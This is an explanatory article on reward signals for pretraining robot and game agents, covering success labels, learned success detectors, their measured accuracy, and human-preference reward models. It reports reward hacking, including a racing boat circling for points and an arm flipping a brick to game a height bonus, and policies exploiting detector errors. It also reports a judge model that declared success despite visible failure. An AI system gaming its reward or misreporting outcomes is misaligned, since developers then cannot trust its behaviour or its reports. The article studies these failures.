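# General-purpose reward signals for pretraining agents: success labels, human preferences, interventions and embedding distance

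## What is a reward, and what would make one general enough for pretraining?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, based on how well it did. Training then adjusts the agent so that later attempts get more reward. This method has produced superhuman players of board games and video games, where the rules determine the reward. Most real tasks, such as tidying a kitchen, have no built-in score, so developers have mostly trained general-purpose agents to copy recordings of people instead.

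A reward that worked for any task would let agents learn from their own attempts, including failures, starting in pretraining. Researchers have four main candidates: labels that mark whether an attempt succeeded, human judgements of which attempt was better, moments when a person had to take over, and distance to a goal in a neural network's learned representation.

### Policies, rollouts and returns

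A robot arm is given the instruction "put the red cup on the shelf". Many times a second, it receives an observation consisting of camera images and its joint positions. Its policy, written π(a|o), assigns a probability to every action a given the observation o, and the arm carries out an action drawn from those probabilities. One complete recorded attempt is called a rollout, though many papers call it a "trajectory" or "episode".

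At each step t of the rollout the arm receives a reward r_t. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the average over the rollouts that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the arm earns 1 at the step when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at every other step. Success at step 100 is then worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and success at step 200 only about 0.13. Training will therefore favour the quicker policy, even without an explicit rule about speed.

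A value function estimates how much more reward a given policy will collect from a given situation. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discount, the value is the chance of succeeding. It might be 0.9 when the gripper holds the cup just above the shelf, and 0.1 when the cup has rolled under the table. A more skilful policy would retrieve the cup more often, so the same scene would have a higher value. The reward for success would still be 1, because it represents what people want from the arm, not how well a particular policy achieves it.

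Rewards can be sparse or dense. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses the simplest sparse reward, in which a human supervisor labels the end of each attempt and the last step earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If a robot arm never gets a cup onto a shelf by luck, every attempt earns 0, whether it was a near miss or a wild swing. A dense reward, such as the negative of the distance between cup and shelf at every step, grades partial attempts too.

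*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) compares rewarding only success with also rewarding progress, using a simulated arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for success alone, the arm could learn to grasp a brick, and could separately learn to stack a brick that started in its hand, but it never learned the whole sequence. With an extra 0.25 for grasping, it slowly learned to grasp but got no further. Another 0.125 for getting near the brick only made it learn to grasp faster. The arm learned the full task only when the reward also included terms that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

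### Imitation first, reinforcement later

Imitation learning needs no reward. People steer the robot through the task, usually by remote control, and the policy learns to reproduce what they did. The common version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to give a higher probability to the demonstrator's action. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023, *Foundation Models for Decision Making*).

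Much of the evidence on general rewards comes from vision-language-action policies, which control robots. Developers typically build one by taking a vision-language model, a network that already handles images and text from the web, and adding a module that produces motor commands. The policy that Xu and colleagues build on takes up to four camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings, and outputs 50 actions covering one second of movement. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence, perhaps 20 actions, and then the policy generates a new sequence from updated observations. Developers typically train these policies by imitation. *RL²-VLA* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the likelihood of the recorded action sequences in a large demonstration dataset.

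Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, covering many tasks and often many robots. Post-training then adapts or improves the resulting model. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) uses two stages of pretraining, then fine-tuning on demonstrations, then reinforcement learning. The paper's reason for adding reinforcement learning is that success in a live attempt depends on the whole course of the attempt, which no imitation objective can optimise directly.

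*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond imitation because of two well-known limits. First, errors compound. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far left and tips the cup, the policy may face a scene that no demonstrator ever produced, and its next action is likely to be worse. Second, a policy that copies can at best match the demonstrations. A pure imitator also has no good use for a failed rollout, because copying it would teach the failure. A reward makes the rollout usable by marking the attempt as one to avoid. *π\*0.6* uses reward in pretraining itself, over tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which is unusual because reward normally comes after pretraining.

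### Why scores and distance formulas do not carry over

A game's score often works as a reward for training on that game alone. One problem with using scores across games is that their scales differ. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives the highest possible returns in a standard set of Atari games as 10 for Surround and 89 million for VideoPinball. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2013) wanted to use the same training settings for seven games, so they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They noted that the agent could then no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one.

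A score can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

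For robots, the usual substitute is a distance formula. *CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) describes the common recipe as the sum of the distances between gripper, object and goal, often with a bonus for holding the object. For the cup, that would be the distance from hand to cup plus the distance from cup to shelf. The formula needs coordinates, which a camera image does not contain. A simulator already has them, but in a real kitchen someone has to install equipment to track the cup. It is also hard to say what the formula would be for tasks that don't reduce to a distance between two points, such as folding a shirt or cleaning a table.

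Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, shows how much work it takes to write rewards by hand. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the first designers wrote one reward function for picking up and placing an object, then cut it down for the other tasks. On some tasks, no amount of training with these rewards produced a policy with a high success rate. The rewards were then rewritten as 50 mostly unique functions, each with a maximum near 10, whereas the old pick-and-place reward had reached about 1,200. With the new functions, a standard algorithm trained on each task separately reached roughly 90 per cent success on at least 45 of the 50. The change mattered even more when one agent had to learn all the tasks together. Changing only the reward raised the success rate of one multi-task method, PaCo, from 18.6 to 58.4 per cent on the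 full set. All this work covered only 50 tasks for one arm, in a simulator that reports the position of every object.

Hand-written rewards also fail in ways their designers do not foresee. In one run by Popov and colleagues, the arm did not stack the brick because stacking would have ended the reward for grasping. In another, it flipped the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made this second case well known. The designers had measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. A correction in the paper's online discussion adds that the arm earned a fixed bonus once that face was more than 3 centimetres up, so a flip was enough to collect it. A full description of "stacked" would also require the brick to be the right way up and aligned with the one below, and Krakovna and colleagues point out how easily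 a designer omits one such condition. The cup formula has a similar flaw, because a cup pressed against the underside of the shelf is very close to its goal by distance but is not on the shelf.

Some researchers have looked for reward formulas that cover many tasks. One idea is to reward a robot for moving an object along the path the object took in a video of a person. *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains that this can fail when, for example, the task is to put something into a box that has moved, because the old path may run into the box's side.

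### Rewards that leave the task out

Another escape from writing a reward per task is to use one that mentions no task. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey these intrinsic rewards. The best known is curiosity. The agent trains a second network f to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is proportional to the squared prediction error:

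r_t ∝ ‖ f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1}) ‖²

Here φ turns an observation into a short list of numbers. High error indicates an unfamiliar situation, so the agent goes where it has something to learn. Other intrinsic rewards encourage the agent to cover as many different situations as possible, or to learn skills distinct enough that an observer could tell from the outcome which one the agent used.

Agents pretrained this way can adapt quickly when given a task, and the reward needs no labels. But the reward carries no information about what people want. The arm may well earn more curiosity reward for knocking the cup off the table in new ways than for placing it neatly on the shelf, since a neat placement soon becomes predictable. Curiosity can also trap an agent in front of pure randomness, such as TV static, because it never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Intrinsic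 rewards can therefore help an agent explore, but something else has to specify the task.

### One function for every task

That something can enter the reward as an input. A hand-written reward is a separate function for each task, with the cup and the shelf built into the code. A general reward is one function that takes the task as an argument:

R(task description, evidence of the attempt) → number

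In *D&A* (2026), for example, the evidence is a video, the description is a sentence, and the output is a number from 0 (no progress) to 1 (task complete) at every moment of the video. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier for robot policies in nearly the same way, as a map from a context and a candidate behaviour to a score. To change the task from the red cup to a blue bowl, a user changes only the sentence. The task description may also be a goal image or a demonstration, and the function may be a trained network or a person watching the screen.

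Rewards with the same form can mean different things, so *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 published methods by the question each one answers. If a robot is asked to put a cup on a shelf, a score of 0.8 might be the probability that the cup is on the shelf, the fraction of the task completed, or a rating that is meaningful only when compared with the ratings of other rollouts.

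The four candidate signals differ in the same way. In a hypothetical rollout, the arm lifts the cup and swings it towards the edge of the shelf. An operator takes the controls for two seconds to steer it away from the edge, and the arm then sets the cup down on its side.

| Signal | Question | Answer for this rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Success label | Is it done? | Yes or no, depending on whether "on the shelf" implies upright |
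| Preference | Which is better? | Worse than a rollout that leaves the cup standing |
| Intervention | Did someone have to step in? | Yes, once |
| Embedding distance | How close does it look? | Very close to a picture of the cup on the shelf |

A policy trained on either the first answer or the last might never learn to stand the cup up. The intervention records a danger that left no trace in the final scene. The choice of signal therefore partly determines what the agent learns to get right.

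### Three demands on a general reward

For pretraining, a reward has to apply to new tasks without new engineering. Meta-World's 50 reward functions don't, because each was written for a single task. On real robots, according to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), rewards still come from people labelling attempts by hand or from brittle functions that people tune by trial and error. The tuned functions also need new engineering for each task. Hand labelling does carry over to new tasks, since a person who can judge a cup on a shelf can judge a bowl in a sink, but it is expensive.

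The reward must also be practical to query on every rollout. Ten thousand hours of half-minute attempts make 1.2 million rollouts, and a person who spent ten seconds judging each one would need about 3,300 hours. A well-funded laboratory could pay for that once, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new rollouts as the policy changes, so the judging would have to be repeated every round. A dense reward would require many times more judgments.

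Finally, the reward has to remain accurate when a policy is trained to maximise it. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly passes 2 failed rollouts in every 100, say those in which the cup hangs in front of the shelf and from the camera's angle seems to rest on it. If the judge is used to filter a fixed collection of recordings, a few bad ones get through. But a policy trained against the judge gets full reward for holding the cup in front of the shelf, and may come to do so every time. Liang and colleagues state the general rule that the harder a policy optimises against a reward, the more faithful to the task the reward has to be. Selecting the best of several finished attempts requires only that the judge rank them correctly, while in step-by-step training the policy can exploit any gap between the score and the task.

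The second and third demands conflict. Wan and colleagues compared roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, from human verdicts to signals that a policy computes about itself, and found that verdicts became less trustworthy as they became easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent. Human judgement is hard to obtain but closest to what people want, which is why many of the easier methods are trained on it.

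## How does a success label become a reward?

A success label can serve directly as a sparse reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure at the last step, with no reward before it. This reward is the same for every task, so it works wherever someone can check the outcome. Amin and colleagues chose a success label for *π\*0.6* for that reason. But a rollout may contain hundreds of actions, and one label at the end does not show which of them mattered. Identifying them is the credit assignment problem, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes as finding the key moments in a sequence of decisions that best explain the result.

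### Spreading one label over a rollout

The usual tool for credit assignment is the value function. Training often builds it by bootstrapping, which means updating the estimate for each situation from the estimate for the next one:

V(s_t) ← r_t + γV(s_{t+1})

Suppose a robot arm puts a cup on a shelf in five stages: reach, grasp, lift, carry and place. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the arm succeeds once. On the first pass through this rollout, only the value of the situation just before placing changes, rising to 1, because only placing earned a reward. On the second pass, the value before carrying rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Further passes give 0.81 before lifting, 0.73 before grasping and 0.66 before reaching.

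Later failures pull these numbers down. Say the value before carrying has settled at 0.6, and in a new rollout the arm jerks and the cup slips into a position worth only 0.1. Training scores the jerk by comparing the value before and after it:

r + γV(after) − V(before) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.51

The negative result makes the jerk less likely in future, although nobody labelled the slip.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the probability of eventual success, which is the undiscounted value, as a dense reward. The reward at step t is r_t = E[r_T | F_t], where r_T is the final label and F_t is everything observed up to step t. The paper proves that bootstrapping from the final labels alone recovers these probabilities. Amin and colleagues instead give a reward of −1 at each step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty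 at the end of a failure, so on a successful rollout the value is minus the number of steps remaining.

### A policy that almost never succeeds

None of this works without some successful attempts. If an arm succeeds once in 100 attempts, the 99 failures all carry the same label, and the one success may have been luck.

The problem is easy to quantify for a family of methods that is common in language-model training. These methods use no value function. They run a group of attempts at the same task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average:

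advantage of attempt i = r_i − average reward of the group

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. When every attempt in the group fails, every advantage is 0 and the policy does not change. With groups of eight, all eight attempts fail in 92 per cent of groups (0.99⁸) if the success rate is 1 per cent, and in 17 per cent if it is 20 per cent.

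*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a "sparse-reward wall" that engineers hit while training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs in software repositories. After they had stabilised the run, the average reward was no higher at step 146 than at step 16, and only about 5 per cent of rollouts passed any test. The model learned little even from a success, because the single final reward did not identify which of roughly ten commands had fixed the bug.

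Better credit assignment does not solve the problem of a starting model that never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. All four finished with a success rate of zero, even though the two that estimate the value of intermediate steps were trained about five times longer. On an easier version, where the starting model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, all four learned the task. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found the same pattern in models that solve puzzles by generating video. A yes-or-no reward was enough for mazes, which the model could already often solve, but gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles where success started near zero.

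In robotics, demonstrations are the common way to get the first successes when rewards are rare. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a simulated arm had to stack blocks and earned a reward only when every block was in place. Hindsight experience replay, a method that uses no demonstrations and learns from failures by treating whatever the arm achieved as the goal, never stacked two blocks. Imitation alone succeeded 65 per cent of the time with two blocks and 1 per cent with three. Combining demonstrations with the sparse reward raised success to 99 per cent on both tasks. Training on a success label can therefore improve a policy well beyond its demonstrations, but something else has to produce the first successes.

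### Where the labels come from

In a simulator, a short program can supply the label. The stacking program checked whether each block was within 5 centimetres of its target. Such a check takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same state, but it needs the exact position of every object. Wan and colleagues list true-or-false checks of the final state as a simulation-only method and cite the robot benchmarks LIBERO and CALVIN as examples.

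People can label almost anything, though they don't always agree. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) puts the balanced accuracy of human judges at about 88 per cent on tasks in a simulated house, because raters disagreed with one another. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge recognises and the share of failures it recognises, so guessing scores 50 per cent. A single rater can also be unsure. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person tried to label 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared online and found 65 too ambiguous to judge.

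A learned success detector is a network that labels a rollout as a success or failure from video, without a human judge. Chen's detector takes 0.26 seconds per rollout on one data-centre GPU, which costs about $0.19 per 1,000 labels. Labelling 1.2 million rollouts would cost around $230 in computing time, plus the cost of handling the video, whereas a person would need thousands of hours. At that price, it is affordable to label every rollout in every round of training, so the remaining concern is whether the labels are correct.

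### Learning from pictures of the goal

Early detectors handled one task each. A user supplied images of the finished task, a classifier learned to tell them from other images, and its output served as the reward. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, explain why this tends to fail. The classifier needs examples of failure, and the obvious source is a policy that moves at random. Once training starts, though, the policy reaches situations that resemble neither set of images, where the classifier's output is little better than a guess. If the output happens to be high in one of these situations, the policy will learn to go there. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of a cup on a shelf might have learned only to detect a raised arm, and would reward the arm for reaching up empty-handed.

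Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy collects rollouts, the classifier learns to separate the user's examples from the situations in those rollouts, and the policy then trains against the updated classifier. If the policy has found a false goal, the false goal appears among the next round's negative examples and its score falls. The classifier has the form

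D(s,a) = p(s,a) / (p(s,a) + π(a|s))

where p is a learned score for how typical a situation and action are of success, and π is the policy's own probability of that action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. The first term draws the policy towards success, and the second rewards it for keeping its actions varied.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. On average, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. With a true reward of 1 for being inside the goal area, it ended 1.61 metres away. Fu and colleagues attribute VICE's advantage over the true reward to the classifier's graded output, which can rise as the robot approaches the goal and so acts as a dense reward. The averages come from only five runs that varied widely, and the true reward did better than VICE in a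 simple maze. Still, the fixed classifier came last on all three tasks.

VICE treats everything the policy does as a negative example, including real successes. A policy that always succeeds would produce situations just like the user's examples, and the classifier could no longer tell them apart. The classifier is therefore useful for training one policy but unreliable for evaluating anything else. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) fixed this by having a person label some of the situations the robot reaches during training, selected by the algorithm, as successes or failures. Real successes then get the right label, and the user no longer has to imagine every kind of failure in advance.

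Small single-task classifiers are still used, for example in HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*). For agents that must do many tasks, researchers moved on to shared detectors.

### One detector for many tasks

In *MT-Opt* (2021), Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues at Google used data from seven robots to train one policy and one success detector for 12 tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting food on a plate. At the end of each rollout, the detector received the final camera image and a code for the task, and estimated the probability of success. The system converted this probability to a reward of 0 or 1.

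To define a task, a user arranged objects by hand to show what success looks like, then showed near misses, such as food lying beside the plate. The team filmed successes and failures in pairs so that the success detector would not learn to rely on the user's hands or the background. After this initial training, people kept labelling images and retraining the detector as the robots encountered new lighting and situations, for a total of about 5,000 images per task.

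The shared detector also let one rollout serve several tasks. A robot told to lift any object might pick up a toy sausage, and the detector could then count that rollout as a success at lifting a sausage. The robots had lifted the sausage only 800 times when asked to, but 11,200 times while lifting objects in general. A policy trained on all those successes, plus 4,600 failures at the sausage task, succeeded 3 per cent of the time. The 12-task policy had the same successes as well as failures from other tasks, and reached 39 per cent. Some of that gain may come from learning 12 tasks together rather than from the extra failures. The average success rate was 58 per cent when only similar tasks shared rollouts, but 35 per cent when every rollout counted towards every task.

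*MT-Opt* overcame sparse rewards by starting with easy tasks. Crude scripted programs produced the first successful lifts and placements, and policies for easy tasks then occasionally succeeded at harder ones. The success detector did not scale, because it identified each task by a number that had no meaning to carry over to other tasks. Every new task therefore needed its own large set of labelled images.

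### Asking a model that understands the instruction

Du and colleagues replaced the task code with a question in words, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, to answer yes or no about short video clips, and compared it with detectors built for each setting. In the simulated house, the two were about equally good on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the purpose-built detector fell to 49.9 per cent balanced accuracy, which is chance, while Flamingo did slightly better at 59.3 per cent.

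The gap was much larger when the researchers moved the camera. On a real robot inserting medium-sized gears, the purpose-built detector's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 53.1 per cent when the view changed from the front of the basket to the back, while Flamingo's fell only from 94.4 to 89.8 per cent. With the original camera, the purpose-built detectors were more accurate than Flamingo on all six gear tasks. Flamingo's lower accuracy there may matter little if the detector only filters data. Policies that imitated the rollouts Flamingo approved inserted a large gear 30 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when the purpose-built detector selected the rollouts.

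Flamingo needed fine-tuning to do better than chance in the simulated house, but newer general-purpose models often don't. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, and combines the results from several prompts. On 279 robot attempts, Qwen3-VL-32B without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.930 for a detector from *Robometer* (2026) that had been trained for the task. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

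The accuracy of a vision-language model's success labels depends heavily on which images it sees. Liu and colleagues asked an unmodified model whether a simulated arm had closed a tap. It was right 42 per cent of the time from the current image alone, and every time on that test set when they added images of the start and of the finished task. In another test, the model recognised only 20 per cent of successes when the arm was in an unusual position. Their system therefore picks the frame that looks most like success and asks the model about that one. It still needed a second, dense reward for following a generated video of the task, because a policy starting from scratch succeeded too rarely to learn from the success labels alone.

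### How accurate detectors are now

Most published accuracy figures come from tests on the same kind of data the detector was trained on. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, most of them using real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than being staged or edited. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four when successes and failures are weighted equally.

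Detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On a set of precise assembly tasks, the best score in the main comparison was 0.60. This is partly because the decisive detail may occupy a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, but most of the errors remained.

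The five models built to detect robot failures all scored below the general models they were made from, though for two of them the gap was tiny. The published accuracy of one of the five, RoboFAC-7B, is misleading. It scored 80.6 per cent on a test set in which 79.7 per cent of attempts were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored nearly as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

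The stronger models seem to err the other way, by reporting success too often. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it often noticed a doubtful detail and then declared success anyway. In one case the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. This was an informal reading of some of one model's mistakes, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. It is consistent with *VLAW* (2026), which found that a different model gave too many false positives when asked for a plain yes or no.

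Chen tested the newest models, which FailBench did not include. On recordings from a familiar type of low-cost arm, RoboJev reached 95.2 per cent balanced accuracy and GPT-6 Astra 93.3 per cent. On recordings from laboratories and robots absent from its robot training data, RoboJev fell to 78.2 per cent. The model it was built from scored 79.4 per cent on the same recordings, so RoboJev's extra training did not help there. That base model had no robot-specific training to overfit to, yet its score also fell, from 88.1 per cent, which suggests that the new recordings were harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra ranked these attempts slightly less well than RoboJev, but it saw only four frames of each, while RoboJev saw at least ten.

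Sometimes a video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of moving a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf next to a blue bowl, where no single camera shows enough to tell. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on real-robot videos and found the strongest good enough to rank and filter finished attempts, but none of them signalled when the view needed to judge success was missing.

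### Rare successes make good detectors unreliable

Even a detector far better than the best on FailBench can produce poor labels if the policy rarely succeeds. For example, a detector that catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly passes 5 per cent of failures has a balanced accuracy of 92.5 per cent. If the policy succeeds 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 rollouts contain an average of 50 successes and 950 failures. The detector passes about 45 of the successes and 47.5 of the failures, so only about 49 per cent of the rollouts it marks as successful actually succeeded.

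In general, if p is the policy's success rate, the share of marked successes that are real is:

(p × share of successes caught) / (p × share of successes caught + (1 − p) × share of failures passed)

The table compares this detector with one that correctly labels 77 per cent of successes and 77 per cent of failures, the same balanced accuracy as the best model on FailBench.

| Policy's success rate | Real share, detector with 90% caught and 5% wrongly passed | Real share, detector with 77% caught and 23% wrongly passed |
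|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 5% | 49% | 15% |
| 20% | 82% | 46% |
| 50% | 95% | 77% |

The labels are worst at the start of training, when the policy has the most to learn. This is another reason to begin with imitation, since a policy that already succeeds half the time gets much cleaner labels from the same detector. The calculation also assumes that the policy doesn't exploit the detector's mistakes, though training may well lead it to.

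A stricter threshold can reduce false positives. *VLAW* counted a rollout as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives dropped substantially. A stricter threshold also leaves more real successes unrewarded, but for the policy that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, it is usually still worth using. If it caught only 70 per cent of successes but passed just 1 per cent of failures, 79 per cent of the rollouts marked as successes would be real successes.

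The more often a success detector runs during an attempt, the more chances it has to make a mistake. In *Robometer*'s experiments, an attempt ends as soon as the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. With this rule, a single false positive rewards an unsuccessful attempt and ends it before the agent can finish the task.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A perfect success detector would still give the same reward to an arm that places a cup smoothly and to one that nearly drops it three times. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) found that a policy trained on a yes-or-no reward failed to converge reliably in its simulated tasks. The paper attributes this to the reward treating barely successful and efficient rollouts alike. Discounting the reward or penalizing each step encourages speed, but speed is only one part of quality, and a faster arm may be rougher.

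Safety and side effects are harder still to capture with a success label. The arm can knock a glass off the counter and still put the cup on the shelf. If the detector receives only the last image, as in *MT-Opt*, that image may not show the accident. Developers can add more questions, such as whether anything fell or whether the arm hit the shelf, but they have to think of each one in advance, as with a hand-written reward.

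Credit for partial completion is easier to add and can make a large difference. In the 2017 stacking experiments, the method that combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning succeeded at stacking four blocks 1 per cent of the time when only the complete stack was rewarded, and 91 per cent of the time when each block in its place was rewarded. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports a smaller gain on a set of simulated robot tasks, from 85.8 to 90.2 per cent, after adding a learned reward for intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale in *RoboReward* also gives credit for partial success.

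Verdicts are also least certain in the middle of the scale. To get clear labels for FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues left out attempts marked "suboptimal" in one source, marked as partial progress in another, or graded 4 out of 5 in RoboReward's data. The best detector's score of 0.77 therefore comes from a test that excludes many of the attempts that are hardest to judge.

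## How do human preferences become a reward?

A success label gives the same reward to two successful rollouts, even if one is smooth and the other clumsy. A person who watches both can easily say which was better, and can also rank two failures. Giving each rollout a number is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people were much more consistent when they compared two clips than when they scored clips one at a time. Reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward, so the researchers trained a network, called a reward model, to produce numbers that agree with the comparisons.

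### The training loop

Training starts with a policy that acts at random and an untrained reward model. Three processes then run side by side:

1. The policy attempts the task, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to get more reward from the reward model.
2. A person compares pairs of clips from those attempts, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
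3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

This arrangement saves people a lot of time. Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements on less than 1 per cent of their agents' experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model r̂ gives a number to every step of a clip. Let R_A be the sum of those numbers over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the two sums into the probability that a person prefers A:

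P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the rewards sum to 2 for a clip where the arm lifts the cup cleanly and to 1 for a clip where it fumbles. The predicted chance that a person prefers the clean lift is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Equal sums would give 50 per cent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

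Training adjusts r̂ to minimise this loss over all the compared pairs:

loss = −Σ [ μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A) ]

Here μ_A is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie, and μ_B is 1 − μ_A. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses the clean lift, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose the fumble. Choosing the fumble also changes the reward model more, because the model considered it less likely. A tie moves the two clips' summed rewards closer together. Nobody labels individual steps, but similar steps recur in many clips, and those that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with higher rewards, so judgements about whole clips produce a dense reward.

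The formula also assumes that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other, but they sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, warns that people may also have biases that the formula does not describe, and that the reward model may then infer the wrong preferences.

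### No zero point and no natural scale

Suppose both clips last 25 steps and the reward model adds 0.1 to the reward for every step. The sums rise from 2 and 1 to 4.5 and 3.5, but their difference is still 1, so the prediction stays at 73 per cent. Comparing clips of equal length therefore cannot reveal whether the reward model has added such a constant.

The constant can still affect the policy. If an attempt ends as soon as the cup is on the shelf, an extra 0.1 per step rewards the arm for taking longer, and an extra −0.1 rewards it for ending the attempt quickly. Christiano and colleagues also removed variable-length attempts from their experiments, but they did so because ending an attempt when the robot falls over reveals part of the task.

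The scale of the rewards is also hard to interpret. Doubling every reward in the example would raise the prediction from 73 to 88 per cent, so the scale reflects how consistently people choose one clip over another, not how much better it is. If everyone always prefers the clean lift, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two sums grows, even if the difference hardly matters to anyone. Developers therefore usually penalise very large rewards or rescale them before training the policy. The fitted rewards rank behaviour within a task, but a reward of 2 from one task's model isn't comparable with a reward of 2 from another's.

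### What a few hundred comparisons can teach

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. Each task had a true reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also tried synthetic labels from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these labels, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

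Seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 human labels, results were usually similar to those from synthetic labels or slightly worse. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. Each human-labelled result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

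People took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The method is most useful when no reward exists. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a much less elegant backflip.

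### When the reward rises and the score falls

In one variant of the 2017 experiments, which used synthetic labels, all the comparisons came from the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

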